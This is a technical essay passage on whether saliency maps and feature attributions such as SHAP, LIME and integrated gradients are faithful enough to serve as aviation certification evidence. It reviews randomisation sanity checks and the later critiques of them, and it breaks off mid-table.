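# Unfaithful and manipulable post-hoc explanations as certification evidence

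## Post-hoc explanations and what a certifier needs from evidence

Post-hoc explanations are accounts of a trained model's predictions that a separate procedure produces after training. The model may be a neural network with millions of weights or an ensemble of several hundred decision trees, and nobody can tell from its parameters why a given input led to a given output. The procedure perturbs the input and records how the output changes, or differentiates the output with respect to the input, and then summarizes the result in a form a person can understand. Most popular methods produce feature attributions, which give each input feature (a pixel, a word, a column of a table) a number for its importance to one prediction. A saliency map is a feature attribution for an image, shown as a heat map over the pixels. The widely used tools LIME and SHAP produce feature attributions for tables,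 text and images.

Engineers use these methods to debug models, and *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) lists help with regulatory requirements among their possible uses. Certification is the strictest form of that use. An organisation seeking approval for a system (the applicant) submits evidence, and an authority (the certifier) decides whether that evidence justifies approval. An auditor may examine the model or the evidence on the certifier's behalf. If the system contains a learned component, such as a network that finds the runway in a camera image, and the applicant submits heat maps as evidence, the certifier has to decide how much weight to give them.

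### Faithfulness and plausibility

People easily confuse an explanation's faithfulness, the degree to which it reflects what the model computed, with its plausibility, the degree to which it looks reasonable to a person. Suppose a network locates runways by the colour of the grass beside them. A heat map that highlighted the runway edges would be plausible but unfaithful. The certifier needs to see a map that highlights the grass, even though it would look like a mistake.

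In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) apply the distinction from Jacovi and Goldberg's earlier work to SHAP and LIME. They worry that, in legal settings, an unfaithful explanation can make a biased or arbitrary prediction look principled.

Faithfulness is hard to measure because it requires comparing the explanation with the model's computation, which was too complicated to read in the first place. Researchers therefore use proxies, and El Kacemi and colleagues used two. Sufficiency measures whether the highest-scored words alone reproduce the prediction. Comprehensiveness measures how much the prediction changes when those words are masked. They trained LegalBERT, a language model for legal text, on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, with and without an extra training penalty against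 stereotyped associations. With the penalty, classification performance did not change, but the sufficiency of the SHAP explanations got worse in all five training runs. A control penalty built from shuffled word pairs had the same effect. Faithfulness, at least by this proxy, can therefore get worse while accuracy stays the same, and a certifier who looked only at accuracy would miss it.

### How the methods compute their scores

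Write $f(x)$ for the model's score for the output of interest, for example the class "runway", at an input $x$ with features $x_1, x_2$ and so on. The simplest attribution is the gradient,

$$E_{\text{grad}}(x) = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x},$$

which measures how fast the score changes when each feature changes a little. It describes a small neighbourhood of $x$ and nothing further away, and this causes trouble where the score has levelled off. Take a one-feature model $f(x) = \min(x, 1)$ at $x = 2$. The gradient is 0, although the feature is the only reason the score is 1 and not 0. The literature calls this saturation.

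Gradient times input multiplies each feature by its own slope:

$$x \odot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}.$$

Adebayo and colleagues describe it as something that can address saturation, though in the example just given it can't, since 2 times 0 is still 0. Integrated gradients does better there. It starts from a baseline $\bar{x}$, a reference input that stands for the absence of the features (a black image, say), walks in a straight line from the baseline to $x$, and averages the gradient along the way. Feature $i$ gets the attribution

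$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - \bar{x}_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big((1 - s)\,\bar{x} + s\,x\big)\, ds.$$

For $\min(x,1)$ at $x = 2$ with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the average is ½ and the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1. This equals the score at $x$ minus the score at the baseline because integrated gradients has the property of completeness, which means that the attributions sum to the model's output minus its average output on the baseline (here a single input).

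Two further methods belong to image networks. Guided backpropagation changes how the gradient travels back through a ReLU, a unit that passes positive values on and replaces negative ones with zero. If $u$ is the unit's input and $R$ is the signal that arrives from the layer above, ordinary backpropagation hands down $R$ when $u > 0$ and zero otherwise. Guided backpropagation hands down $R$ only when $u > 0$ and $R > 0$:

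$$R_{\text{guided}} = R \cdot \mathbf{1}(u > 0) \cdot \mathbf{1}(R > 0).$$

The pictures come out cleaner. They also stop being, in general, the derivative of the score.

Grad-CAM doesn't go back to the pixels at all. It stops at the last convolutional layer, where the network holds a stack of coarse feature maps $A^1, A^2, \dots$, each a small grid. It averages the gradient of the score over each grid to get a weight for that map, adds the maps up with those weights, and keeps the positive part:

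$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad E_{\text{CAM}} = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big),$$

where $Z$ is the number of cells in a grid. Software then stretches the result to the size of the image. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies that stretched map by the guided backpropagation map to recover pixel-level detail. SmoothGrad is an add-on to any of these methods: it adds random noise to the input several times over and averages the maps.

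All of the methods so far need the model's gradients. LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, needs only the ability to run the model. It divides the input into pieces that a person would recognise, such as words or patches of an image, and makes many copies in which it has switched some of the pieces off. For text, "off" means deleting the word. For images it means replacing the patch with an average of its neighbours. LIME runs the model on every copy, gives more weight to the copies that resemble the original, and fits a linear function to the results. In symbols, $z'$ is a string of ones and zeros that records which pieces are on, $h_x(z')$ is the corresponding altered input, and $\pi(z')$ is the weight. LIME then looks for the linear function $g$ that minimises

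$$\sum_{z'} \pi(z') \big( f(h_x(z')) - g(z') \big)^2 + \Omega(g),$$

where $\Omega$ is a penalty on complicated answers. The coefficients of $g$ are the attributions.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) comes from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value divides a team's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the team and the prediction as the winnings. For any set $T$ of features, let $v(T)$ be the model's average output when only the values of the features in $T$ are known. Now reveal the features one at a time, in some order, and credit each with the change in $v$ that it brings. The credit usually depends on the order, so SHAP averages over all orders. With $F$ for the full set of $M$ features, feature $i$ receives

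$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|T|!\,(M - |T| - 1)!}{M!} \big( v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T) \big).$$

The number of sets doubles with every feature, which is why working software approximates the sum. One approximation, Kernel SHAP, is LIME's regression with the penalty removed and the weight fixed at

$$\pi(z') = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)},$$

where $|z'|$ counts the features that are on. Lundberg and Lee prove that with this choice the regression returns the Shapley values. LIME's own weights are a matter of judgement and do not.

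Their better-known theorem is that, among all methods that explain a prediction as a sum of one number per feature, only the Shapley values have completeness (which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy) together with two other properties: absent features score zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before. The theorem doesn't settle which method to use, because it applies only after somebody has decided what it means for a feature to be absent. They define absence through a conditional average, the mean output over inputs that share the known values. That is hard to compute, so they approximate it by treating the features as independent, and sometimes by treating the model as linear too. Each of these steps can change $v$, and therefore the Shapley values.

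### One function and three correct answers

A function small enough to check by hand shows how much correct attributions can differ. Let $f(x) = 3x_1 - x_2$ be a warning score for a taxiing aircraft, in invented units, where $x_1$ is speed and $x_2$ is distance to an obstacle. One aircraft has $x = (2, 1)$, so its score is 5. Across all aircraft, the features are independent and have means $(1, 1)$, so the average score is 2.

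| Method | Calculation | Attribution to (speed, distance) | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | slopes of $f$ | (3, −1) | How would the score move if a feature rose slightly? |
| Gradient times input | (2 × 3, 1 × −1) | (6, −1) | How much does each term add to the score, counting from zero? |
| SHAP | (3 × (2 − 1), −1 × (1 − 1)) | (3, 0) | Why does this aircraft score differently from the average one? |

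The SHAP row follows from the definition. With nothing known, the average output is 2. Learning the speed raises it to 5, and learning the distance then changes nothing, because the distance is exactly average. In the other order, the distance again changes nothing and the speed again adds 3. The attributions sum to 3, which is the gap between 5 and 2, as completeness requires. (The rule that Lundberg and Lee print for linear models gives the same attributions but sets the starting value to the model's constant term. That term is 0 here, and the sum would then fall short of 5. The starting value has to be the average output.)

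Integrated gradients gives (6, −1) from a baseline of zero and (3, 0) from a baseline of (1, 1). LIME without its penalty can match any row of the table, depending on how it perturbs the input. It returns the slopes if it adds small random noise to the raw numbers, (6, −1) if it switches features off by setting them to zero, and (3, 0) if it sets them to their means.

These results are all correct, but SHAP's 0 could still mislead a certifier who wants to know whether the warning uses distance at all. The warning does use distance, with a weight of −1, so it would be wrong to read the 0 as "this model ignores distance". That mistake is easy to catch here because the model has only two features and one line of algebra, but a certifier who faces a deep network has no such formula to check against.

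### What certification evidence has to do

Certification evidence supports a specific claim, and the certifier must be able to rely on it when granting approval. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, considers an aircraft emergency braking system that warns the crew when they taxi towards a restricted area. A neural network detects the No Entry signs in camera images. The safety assessment classes a lost warning as a minor failure, which may occur at most once in a thousand flight hours. Analysts divide that allowance among the parts of the system, and the network's share for missed signs is 2 × 10⁻⁴ per flight.

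Heat maps that highlight No Entry signs do not establish that number. They might support a different claim, that the detector responds to the sign and not to the painted line that usually runs beside it. That claim matters too, because a miss rate measured on test images carries over to a new airport only if the network uses features also present at the new airport.

Conventional software gives the certifier firmer evidence than either. Under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, developers break the system's requirements down into high-level and then low-level software requirements and write code to meet them. They also record the links, so a reviewer can trace a piece of code to the requirement it serves, or a requirement to its code and tests. Developers measure which code the requirement-based tests execute. Code that the tests never reach indicates a gap in the tests or the requirements,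 or a function nobody asked for. Pai explains that the guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities for software. Confidence comes from the rigour of the process, and the required rigour rises with the severity of a failure. Testing is only one part of that process because, under DO-178C, testing alone cannot show the absence of errors.

Learned weights break the trace from requirements to code, because training adjusts all of a network's weights together to reduce an error on examples, and no engineer wrote any particular weight to satisfy a requirement. The trace still covers the surrounding program, but that program mostly multiplies matrices. A single image runs nearly all of it whatever the weights are, so full test coverage of the code means very little. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) write in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing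 System* that, in practice, assurance tends to shrink to a score on held-out data, which does not readily distinguish a network with a general mechanism from one that relies on a spurious correlation. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) identifies the same problem with the existing standards and attributes it to the move from requirements-driven to data-driven development.

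The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, or EASA, answered in its Concept Paper of March 2024 with "learning assurance", a documented discipline for the data, the training and the verification of a learned component. Explanations enter beside it. EASA lists certification authorities among the people who need them, and expects them to strengthen the link between input and output, to help detect remaining bias and to support the absence of unintended behaviours. The last of these is close to what tracing and coverage did for ordinary code. For explanations of single outputs the paper names saliency maps and local approximation, the family to which LIME belongs, while calling its list illustrative. (One proposal would go further and make explainability itself a route to certification.)

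EASA's position is slightly circular. It calls explainability impractical without the confidence that learning assurance provides, but it also wants explainability methods to support learning assurance. A heat map could still expose a particular fault in a model that had passed its other checks, but explanations can't be the initial source of confidence. EASA was cautious in 2024 and, for supervised learning, would initially accept no learned components at the two highest criticality levels for aircraft.

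In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) asks for the information that users, organisations and authorities need to understand a system's intended function, limitations, assumptions and outputs, with a level of explanation that fits the safety and operational context. More detailed rules are still proposals. EASA has drafted specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the EU AI Act, and it took comments on a third issue of the Concept Paper until 12 August 2026.

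The conference wording contains no test of faithfulness. The 2024 paper's definition of explainability is closer to one, because it requires information on how a system produces its results to be both "reliable" and understandable, and a merely plausible explanation meets only the second requirement. In the conference paper, EASA also reasons that an AI-based tool may not need qualification, the formal process that shows a tool is fit to rely on, if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. The tool does need qualification if people rely on its output in a safety-related activity without such verification. Attribution software isn't necessarily an AI-based tool, but the same reasoning applies. A certifier who relies on a heat map needs either a way to check the map or good grounds to trust the method that made it.

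### Four questions for an explanation

Four questions bear on whether a post-hoc explanation can serve as evidence of this kind.

A certifier needs to know whether an explanation depends on the model. A heat map that would look the same for a different network carries no information about the one being certified, and researchers have found popular heat maps that do not depend on the network's weights.

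A certifier needs evidence that settles the claim being made. In the warning example, the 0 for distance is a true statement about one aircraft and an average, but it does not support the false claim that the model ignores distance for every aircraft.

Competent methods can disagree even on a simple model. The warning score has two features and no hidden parts, yet it has three defensible attributions. If real models behave the same way, whoever chooses the method also partly determines the finding.

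A certifier needs to know whether an explanation is reliable when the applicant has an interest in the result. The applicant supplies both the model and its explanation, chooses the method, the baseline and the example images, and benefits if the certifier approves the model. A developer who debugs a model for internal use has nothing to gain from a misleading heat map.

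## Saliency maps that stay the same when the weights are randomised

The direct way to test whether a heat map depends on what a network has learned is to destroy that learning and compute the map again. If the map looks the same, it never depended on what the network had learned. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues introduced two tests based on this idea, one that randomises the network's weights and one that randomises its training labels. They reported that several popular methods fail, which gave guided backpropagation a lasting bad reputation, but only some of their results have held up.

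### Scrambling the weights

The main experiment uses Inception v3, a convolutional network that sorts ImageNet photographs into a thousand classes. Adebayo and colleagues computed a heat map for the trained network, replaced the weights nearest the output with random numbers, and computed the map again. They repeated this one block of filters at a time, working back towards the input, until no trained weights remained after 17 stages, a procedure they call cascading randomisation. They also tried independent randomisation, in which one layer at a time gets random weights and the others keep their trained values, so any change in the map comes from that layer alone. Both tests were repeated on smaller networks for handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST).

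They did not want to rely on visual judgement, so they also measured how similar the maps were. Spearman's rank correlation ranks the pixels in each map by importance and correlates the two rankings. They computed it on both the signed attributions and their absolute values. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows. The last measure correlates the two maps' histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which summarise the directions of their edges. Identical maps score 1 on all of these measures. When they compared gradient maps of 50 images with pure noise, the average scores were all within 0.002 of zero.

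Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed drastically as soon as the top layer's weights were randomised, so these methods pass the test. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM fail, because their maps looked much the same after the higher layers were randomised. Integrated gradients and gradient times input had mixed results. The outline of the object stayed visible and the correlation of absolute values stayed high, but individual pixels changed sign and the signed correlation fell to about zero.

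In an example close to a certifier's situation, a network of the same family estimated children's bone age from X-rays. Its guided backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from the map of a copy with entirely random weights, so a doctor shown either map could not have told which network produced it.

An early version of the paper described guided backpropagation as completely invariant to the weights, but Adebayo and colleagues later withdrew this in an erratum on their code page. The map does not depend on the weights of the higher layers. Randomising the lower layers distorts it, although the map of a wholly re-initialised network still looks a lot like the input image. Adebayo and colleagues consider their overall findings unchanged, but the erratum weakens the strong claim that some popular heat maps do not depend on the network's weights at all.

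### Scrambling the labels

The label test uses a network trained on the wrong labels. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7, and trained the network until it gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of its training images. It can only do that by memorising, and on new images it performs at chance. They then compared its heat maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If the maps match, the method can't be showing the relationship between images and labels that the properly trained network learned.

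Methods that multiply by the input do poorly here. In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), the gradient-times-input map of a network trained on shuffled MNIST labels still shows the shape of the digit. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues found the same for integrated gradients in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (2021), and the digit disappeared from the map when they left out the multiplication by the input.

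A conference reviewer of the paper by Adebayo and colleagues doubted that the label test proves what it seems to. To memorise a picture, a network needs features that distinguish it from other pictures, and those may be the same features that help to classify it. Two networks could then use the same strokes of a 3 for different purposes, and similar maps would be correct. The reviewer still hoped to see a difference, which seems reasonable. The label test gives a reason for suspicion but is weaker than the weight test. The applications from 2025 and 2026 discussed below all randomise weights and not labels, presumably both for this reason and because randomising weights doesn't require training a second network.

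### Why a random network still outlines the object

Part of the answer lies in the architecture. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single layer, which slides a 3×3 filter $w$ over a grey image $x$, passes each result through a ReLU, and adds everything up:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i,j} \max\big(0, (w * x)_{ij}\big), \qquad (w * x)_{ij} = \sum_{k,l=-1}^{1} w_{kl}\, x_{i-k,\,j-l}.$$

Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 where the filter's result is zero or more and 0 elsewhere. Away from the border, the gradient at a pixel is

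$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k,l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\, w_{kl}.$$

So the image affects the gradient at a pixel only by determining which of the nine units around that pixel are on. In a flat region, these units are all on or all off, and the gradient is the same throughout. The pattern of on and off units can differ only near an edge.

A single row of pixels with brightness values 3, 3, 3, 3, 1, 1, 1, 1 shows the effect. The filter computes −2 times the left neighbour, plus the pixel itself, plus 2 times the right neighbour. The result is 3 well inside the bright part and 1 well inside the dark part, so those units are on. The two units at the step get −1 and −3, so they are off. The gradient is 1 in the flat parts and 3, 2, −2, −1 across the four pixels around the step. Random numbers in the filter would change these values, but the map could still stand out from its background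 only around the step.

The reviewers also doubted this analysis. One called it hand-wavy and noted that the heat maps of a bird include many parts that are not edges. Another pointed out that a one-layer convolution is an edge detector with pooling on top, so edges in its map may be the right answer. For this toy network they are, because the gradient is its exact derivative. The example explains only how two networks with unrelated weights can produce maps that look alike.

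Adebayo and colleagues then compared the heat maps with the output of an ordinary edge detector, a classical image filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model or training data. Its output looks strikingly similar to some of the saliency maps. Someone who expects the network to use an object's shape will see that shape outlined and take it as confirmation. In a photograph of an airfield, the strongest edges may well belong to the runway. An edge detector would then produce a map that looks plausible to a certifier, even if the network relies on the grass.

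The rest of the answer is multiplication by the input. If a pixel is black and black counts as zero, then gradient times input is zero there for every network ever built. Integrated gradients with a black baseline has the same property. About 80% of a typical MNIST image is black, so two maps of the same digit agree on most of their pixels before anybody looks at the weights. A linear model $f(x) = w \cdot x$ shows the same thing in miniature. Its gradient is $w$, which for random weights is white noise, while integrated gradients returns $(x - \bar{x}) \odot w$, a noisy copy of the input. (The paper prints half that value. The gradient of a linear function is constant along the path, so there is nothing to halve, and half the value would violate completeness. The slip doesn't affect the test results, because a rank correlation ignores a constant factor.)

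### Signs and shared zeros

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note About*, replied to an earlier workshop version of the work and defended integrated gradients, which they had helped to invent. They argued that the method appeared insensitive on MNIST because the comparison took absolute values and counted the pixels that are zero in both maps.

Shared zeros push a rank correlation up very fast. If a share $p$ of the pixels is zero in both maps and the remaining values are positive and unrelated, Spearman's correlation works out at about

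$$\rho \approx \frac{3p}{1 + p + p^2}.$$

With half the pixels black, the correlation is 0.86, and with 80% black it is 0.98. Sundararajan and Taly found the same by simulation, with a correlation above 0.8 when half the pixels were black. When they counted only the pixels that differ from the baseline, the correlation between the trained and randomised networks' maps immediately dropped to around 0.4. It fell no further because both maps are still multiplied by the same brightness values. Multiplying one image by two different random vectors gives products that correlate at 0.424. When the signs were kept, the correlation fell to zero.

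This refutes the claim that the numbers are insensitive to the weights, but it does much less to defend the pictures, which are what a certifier will usually get. Software often plots absolute values on a scale that runs from the smallest to the largest, which discards the sign and the total, the very things that change. By completeness, the total falls with the score and approaches zero as the network loses its weights. Sundararajan and Taly agree that visualisation needs more work, and say they have not shown attribution methods to be trustworthy. A reviewer of Adebayo and colleagues objected to multiplying by the input at all, because zero means "no stroke" in MNIST, but in a photograph there is no good reason to treat black differently from grey or white.

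### Noise passes the test

A program that ignored the network and printed random pixels would get a perfect score on the randomisation test. Its maps before and after randomisation would be unrelated, so their similarity would be about zero.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, turned this into a theorem about SSIM. Take a patch $A$ from one map and the patch $B$ at the same place in the other. Write $m$ for a patch's mean, $v$ for its variance and $c$ for the covariance of the two patches. Then

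$$\text{SSIM}(A, B) = \frac{k_1 + 2\,m_A m_B}{k_1 + m_A^2 + m_B^2} \times \frac{k_2 + 2c}{k_2 + v_A + v_B},$$

where $k_1$ and $k_2$ are small constants. If the patch means are fixed and the covariance is not negative, the expected value is lowest when the covariance is zero, and independent noise achieves that. The gradients of deep ReLU networks are known to behave statistically much like noise. A gradient map may therefore score well because it depends on the weights or because it is noisy, and the score can't separate the two.

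Binder and colleagues also found that the ranking reverses under a different kind of test. They took the first 1,000 ImageNet validation images, replaced the highest-scoring patches one after another with blurred copies, and measured how quickly the network's confidence fell. Guided backpropagation did substantially better than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. So did several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of methods that pass the output score backwards through the network and divide it among each unit's inputs. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that this test is imperfect too, and blurring patches produces somewhat unnatural images. But the reversal at least shows that the two tests of faithfulness don't measure the same thing.

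Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways. One, the Smooth version, computes the map for 50 slightly noisy copies of the image and averages the maps before comparing them, so that noise in the method mostly cancels. Gradient maps then look noticeably more similar before and after randomisation, while the similarity of guided backpropagation maps hardly changes. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrinks, but only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on the VGG-16 network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Noise therefore explains some of the original ranking, but on these figures most of the gap remains.

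The Efficient version drops the comparison of maps altogether. It sorts a map's attribution values into 100 bins, computes the entropy of the histogram, and measures how much the entropy rises when the whole network is random:

$$\xi(e) = -\sum_{i} p_i \log p_i, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}.$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of pixels in bin $i$, and $e$ and $\hat{e}$ are the maps before and after randomisation. A network with randomised weights should give a more disordered map. On this measure, guided backpropagation ranks above the gradient methods that beat it under the original test. A generator of random maps correctly does worse than under the original test, because its entropy is the same before and after. In some settings, though, Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a variant of LRP scored slightly lower than the random generator.

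The Efficient test has its own weakness, because it uses a histogram, which doesn't record where the highlights are. If randomisation moved every highlight from the runway to the sky, the entropy would stay the same and the explanation method would score zero, even though its map had changed completely. Hedström and colleagues also measured how consistently each version of the test behaves under small and large disturbances, on a scale from 0 to 1. The original scored between 0.52 and 0.69 and the Efficient version between 0.55 and 0.74, and not every difference was statistically significant. This improvement is hardly enough to rank explanation methods with confidence.

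### Top-down randomisation leaves half a network

The order of randomisation also matters. Cascading randomisation starts at the output, so the lower layers keep their trained weights for most of the experiment. Binder and colleagues write the network as $g(\phi(x), \theta)$, where $\phi$ is the intact lower part and $\theta$ holds the random weights above it. If a pixel does not affect $\phi(x)$, it cannot affect the network's output, so a faithful map must leave that pixel blank both before and after randomisation.

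They also make a probabilistic argument about the pixels that do matter. When weights are random with mean zero, small activations rarely outweigh large ones. If one group of units is at least ten times as active as another group of the same size, the chance that the weaker group contributes more to a positive output is at most about 3%. Whatever the lower layers respond to strongly will therefore probably still dominate after randomisation, and a faithful map will still show it.

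Independent randomisation has a related problem in networks with skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single late layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores before and after were still clearly correlated. The explanation barely changed, which was correct because the network had barely changed.

Hedström and colleagues ran the cascade in both directions. Every method did better when they started from the pixels. Guided backpropagation and one form of LRP had seemed almost unaffected by the weights, but their maps now changed visibly, as one would expect from the erratum on guided backpropagation.

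This explains why the maps persist, but it doesn't fully justify using them to explain the network's decisions. In the same experiments, accuracy on ImageNet fell to about 0.001, the chance level for a thousand classes, as soon as a single layer was randomised, whichever end the cascade started from. A map that hardly changes when the network loses its ability to tell classes apart may accurately show what the lower layers respond to, but it can't explain why the network chose one class over another. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) shows the same weakness without any randomisation. In a picture that contains both a cat and a dog, one version of LRP gives nearly the same map for "cat" as for "dog".

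### Tasks where the untrained map is also the right one

An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a good map of a trained network highlights the digit, and a map of an untrained network may highlight it too. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, conclude that the task confounds the test. The choice of task affects both the trained model and the images used to compare the maps, so similar maps may reflect the task rather than the method. ImageNet, with its single centred objects, may have the same problem.

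They built tasks on which the correct saliency map for a trained network should differ from the map of an untrained one. In one, they deleted the bottom half of every second digit and trained a network to say whether the digit was complete. In another, they joined pairs of small ImageNet pictures, one from each of two groups of classes, such as an espresso and a baboon, and always took the label from the first group. A network trained on these pairs reached about 77% accuracy. Its guided backpropagation maps highlighted the espresso and left out the baboon, while those of a random network highlighted both, so guided backpropagation passes the randomisation test on these tasks. Plain gradient maps behaved the same way.

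The evidence consists mostly of example pictures and covers two methods. One clear case is enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model, but it doesn't show that the method will respond to randomised weights on another network and task, where the map might again trace the only object in the frame. Yona and Greenfeld draw the more pessimistic lesson that if both methods pass when the test is run carefully, the test may be too weak to choose between methods.

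The results also depend on the kind of input. Kokhlikyan and colleagues compared Inception with BERT, a language model they had trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. On images, integrated gradients kept about twice as much structural similarity to the original map with the input multiplier as without it. On text, both forms changed as soon as the top layer was randomised, and their similarity to the original map fell to about zero. A word enters BERT as a long list of numbers, and the software adds up the attributions over that list, so positive and negative values cancel and little of the input's structure survives. Integrated gradients is therefore sensitive to the weights on text, but this does not by itself show that it is faithful, because noise also does well on such measures.

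The same saliency method can give different results on networks that do the same job. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) reports a method that fails on one of the detectors tested. A pass on someone else's network is therefore weak evidence that the method would pass on the applicant's.

### The test on current architectures

Researchers still routinely run the weight test on new explanation methods, and the old disputes about it continue with newer networks. The choice of similarity measure causes the most trouble. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) presents a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, with a built-in heat map. After full randomisation, the rank correlation of the patches with the original was negative, and the overlap between the top tenth of patches was 0.109, where chance would give 0.10. Yet the map's cosine similarity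 with the original was still 0.963, which on its own would suggest that the map had failed the test. Smooth maps with no negative values, treated as vectors, all point in roughly the same direction, so their cosine similarity is high whatever they highlight.

*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports a case where the measures disagree the other way. After the researchers re-initialised the last three layers of VGG16, the maps from their method SplitLRP kept a rank correlation of about 1.00 and a HOG similarity of about 0.99. Only SSIM fell, to between 0.45 and 0.56. For another interpretable transformer, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports low similarity by rank correlation and higher similarity by Pearson correlation. An applicant free to pick the measure afterwards could probably have reported a pass in all of these cases.

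The lower layers also continue to affect the map after the upper layers have been randomised. *GeoXplain* (2026) applies the cascade to Aurora, a large weather-forecasting model, from the output back to the input. The attributions fade gradually and collapse in every case only once the input encoder is randomised too. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025), the shape of a sea lion vanishes from the map before the fine edges do, because the layers that respond to edges keep their trained weights until late in the cascade.

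Some researchers have changed their practice in response. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM because of the objections by Binder and colleagues, and reports results for a fully random network. The output of the random ResNet-50 no longer depended on which patches of the image were switched on, so LIME and Kernel SHAP returned blank maps, and the researchers set the similarity to zero by convention. Methods that only run the model will tend to pass in this way, because their scores come from its outputs, which change when the weights are randomised. The test therefore provides little information about LIME and SHAP, which are perhaps the tools an applicant is most likely to use.

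Not every new variant of the test is an improvement. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomises the weights of ten randomly chosen layers in networks up to the large transformer ViT-L/16, using 32 images and one random seed. Its second check shuffles the image's pixels and counts a changed map as a pass, so an edge detector would pass easily.

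### Which results survive

| Method | Original result | Later evidence | What stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Pass | Noise lowers its similarity scores (Binder and colleagues); it does worse after smoothing (Hedström and colleagues) | It depends on the weights, but its lead over other methods is doubtful |
| Grad-CAM | Pass | It sometimes ranks below random maps on the Efficient test (Hedström and colleagues) | It depends on the weights |
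| Guided backpropagation | Fail | It changes when the lower layers do (Adebayo and colleagues) and passes on purpose-built tasks (Yona and Greenfeld) | It is largely insensitive to the upper layers on standard image tasks |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Fail | A reviewer suspected an error in the maps | Unsettled |
| Integrated gradients, gradient times input | Outline stays, signs change | The signed correlation falls to zero on MNIST (Sundararajan and Taly) | The numbers depend on the weights; unsigned pictures can hide it |

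A Guided Grad-CAM map is the product of a guided backpropagation map and a Grad-CAM map, so it must be zero wherever the Grad-CAM map is zero. A reviewer of the paper that Adebayo and colleagues submitted noticed that its Guided Grad-CAM maps looked identical to the guided backpropagation maps, even in a corner where Grad-CAM was zero. If they were identical, the entry for Guided Grad-CAM is a second measurement of guided backpropagation.

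### What a pass or a fail is worth to a certifier

If randomising all the weights in the applicant's own network changes its outputs but not its signed heat map, the map contains nothing that came from training and can't support any claim about what the network learned. Later criticisms of the test don't refute this. Binder and colleagues accept that changing the weights should change the explanation, and they recommend the test for this yes-or-no use, but not for ranking explanation methods.

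Clear failures are rare, however. Hedström and colleagues found that the maps from every method they tried changed to some degree, so all the methods pass a yes-or-no version of the test. Partial failures will be more common, and what they rule out depends on the claim the map is meant to support. Suppose a map for the No Entry sign detector ignores the upper layers. The lower layers presumably respond to both the sign and the painted line beside it, and the upper layers determine which one counts, so the map can't show that the detector relies on the sign rather than the line.

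Passing the randomisation tests proves very little about whether a saliency map is faithful. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a reporting checklist for attribution methods, treats both tests as necessary but not sufficient, and *GeoXplain* treats its own results the same way. For example, a method could compute the ordinary gradient map and flip it left to right. The flipped map changes whenever the gradient map changes, so it gets practically the same score on every version of the test, even though it always points to the wrong side of the picture.

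## What a SHAP or integrated-gradients score proves about a model

SHAP values and integrated gradients both change when a network's weights change, so the complaint against guided backpropagation doesn't apply to them. But even if an honest applicant picks a sensible baseline and computes every score exactly, the certifier may not be able to tell from the scores whether more speed raises the taxi warning, or whether the sign detector uses the painted line. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that the scores can be no better than a coin toss for drawing such conclusions, unless the certifier already knows a good deal about the model.

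### Same attribution, opposite slopes

A model with a single feature $t$ is enough to show the problem. Let the input be $t = 1$ and the baseline $t = 0$. With only one feature, completeness fixes the attribution at $f(1) - f(0)$, whichever complete method the applicant uses. Each function below is 0 at $t = 0$ and keeps its final slope slightly past $t = 1$.

| Function between 0 and 1 | Attribution at 1 | Slope at 1 |
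|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Falls to −0.5 at $t = 0.5$, then rises to 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Rises to 0.5 at $t = 0.5$, then falls to 0 | 0 | −1 |
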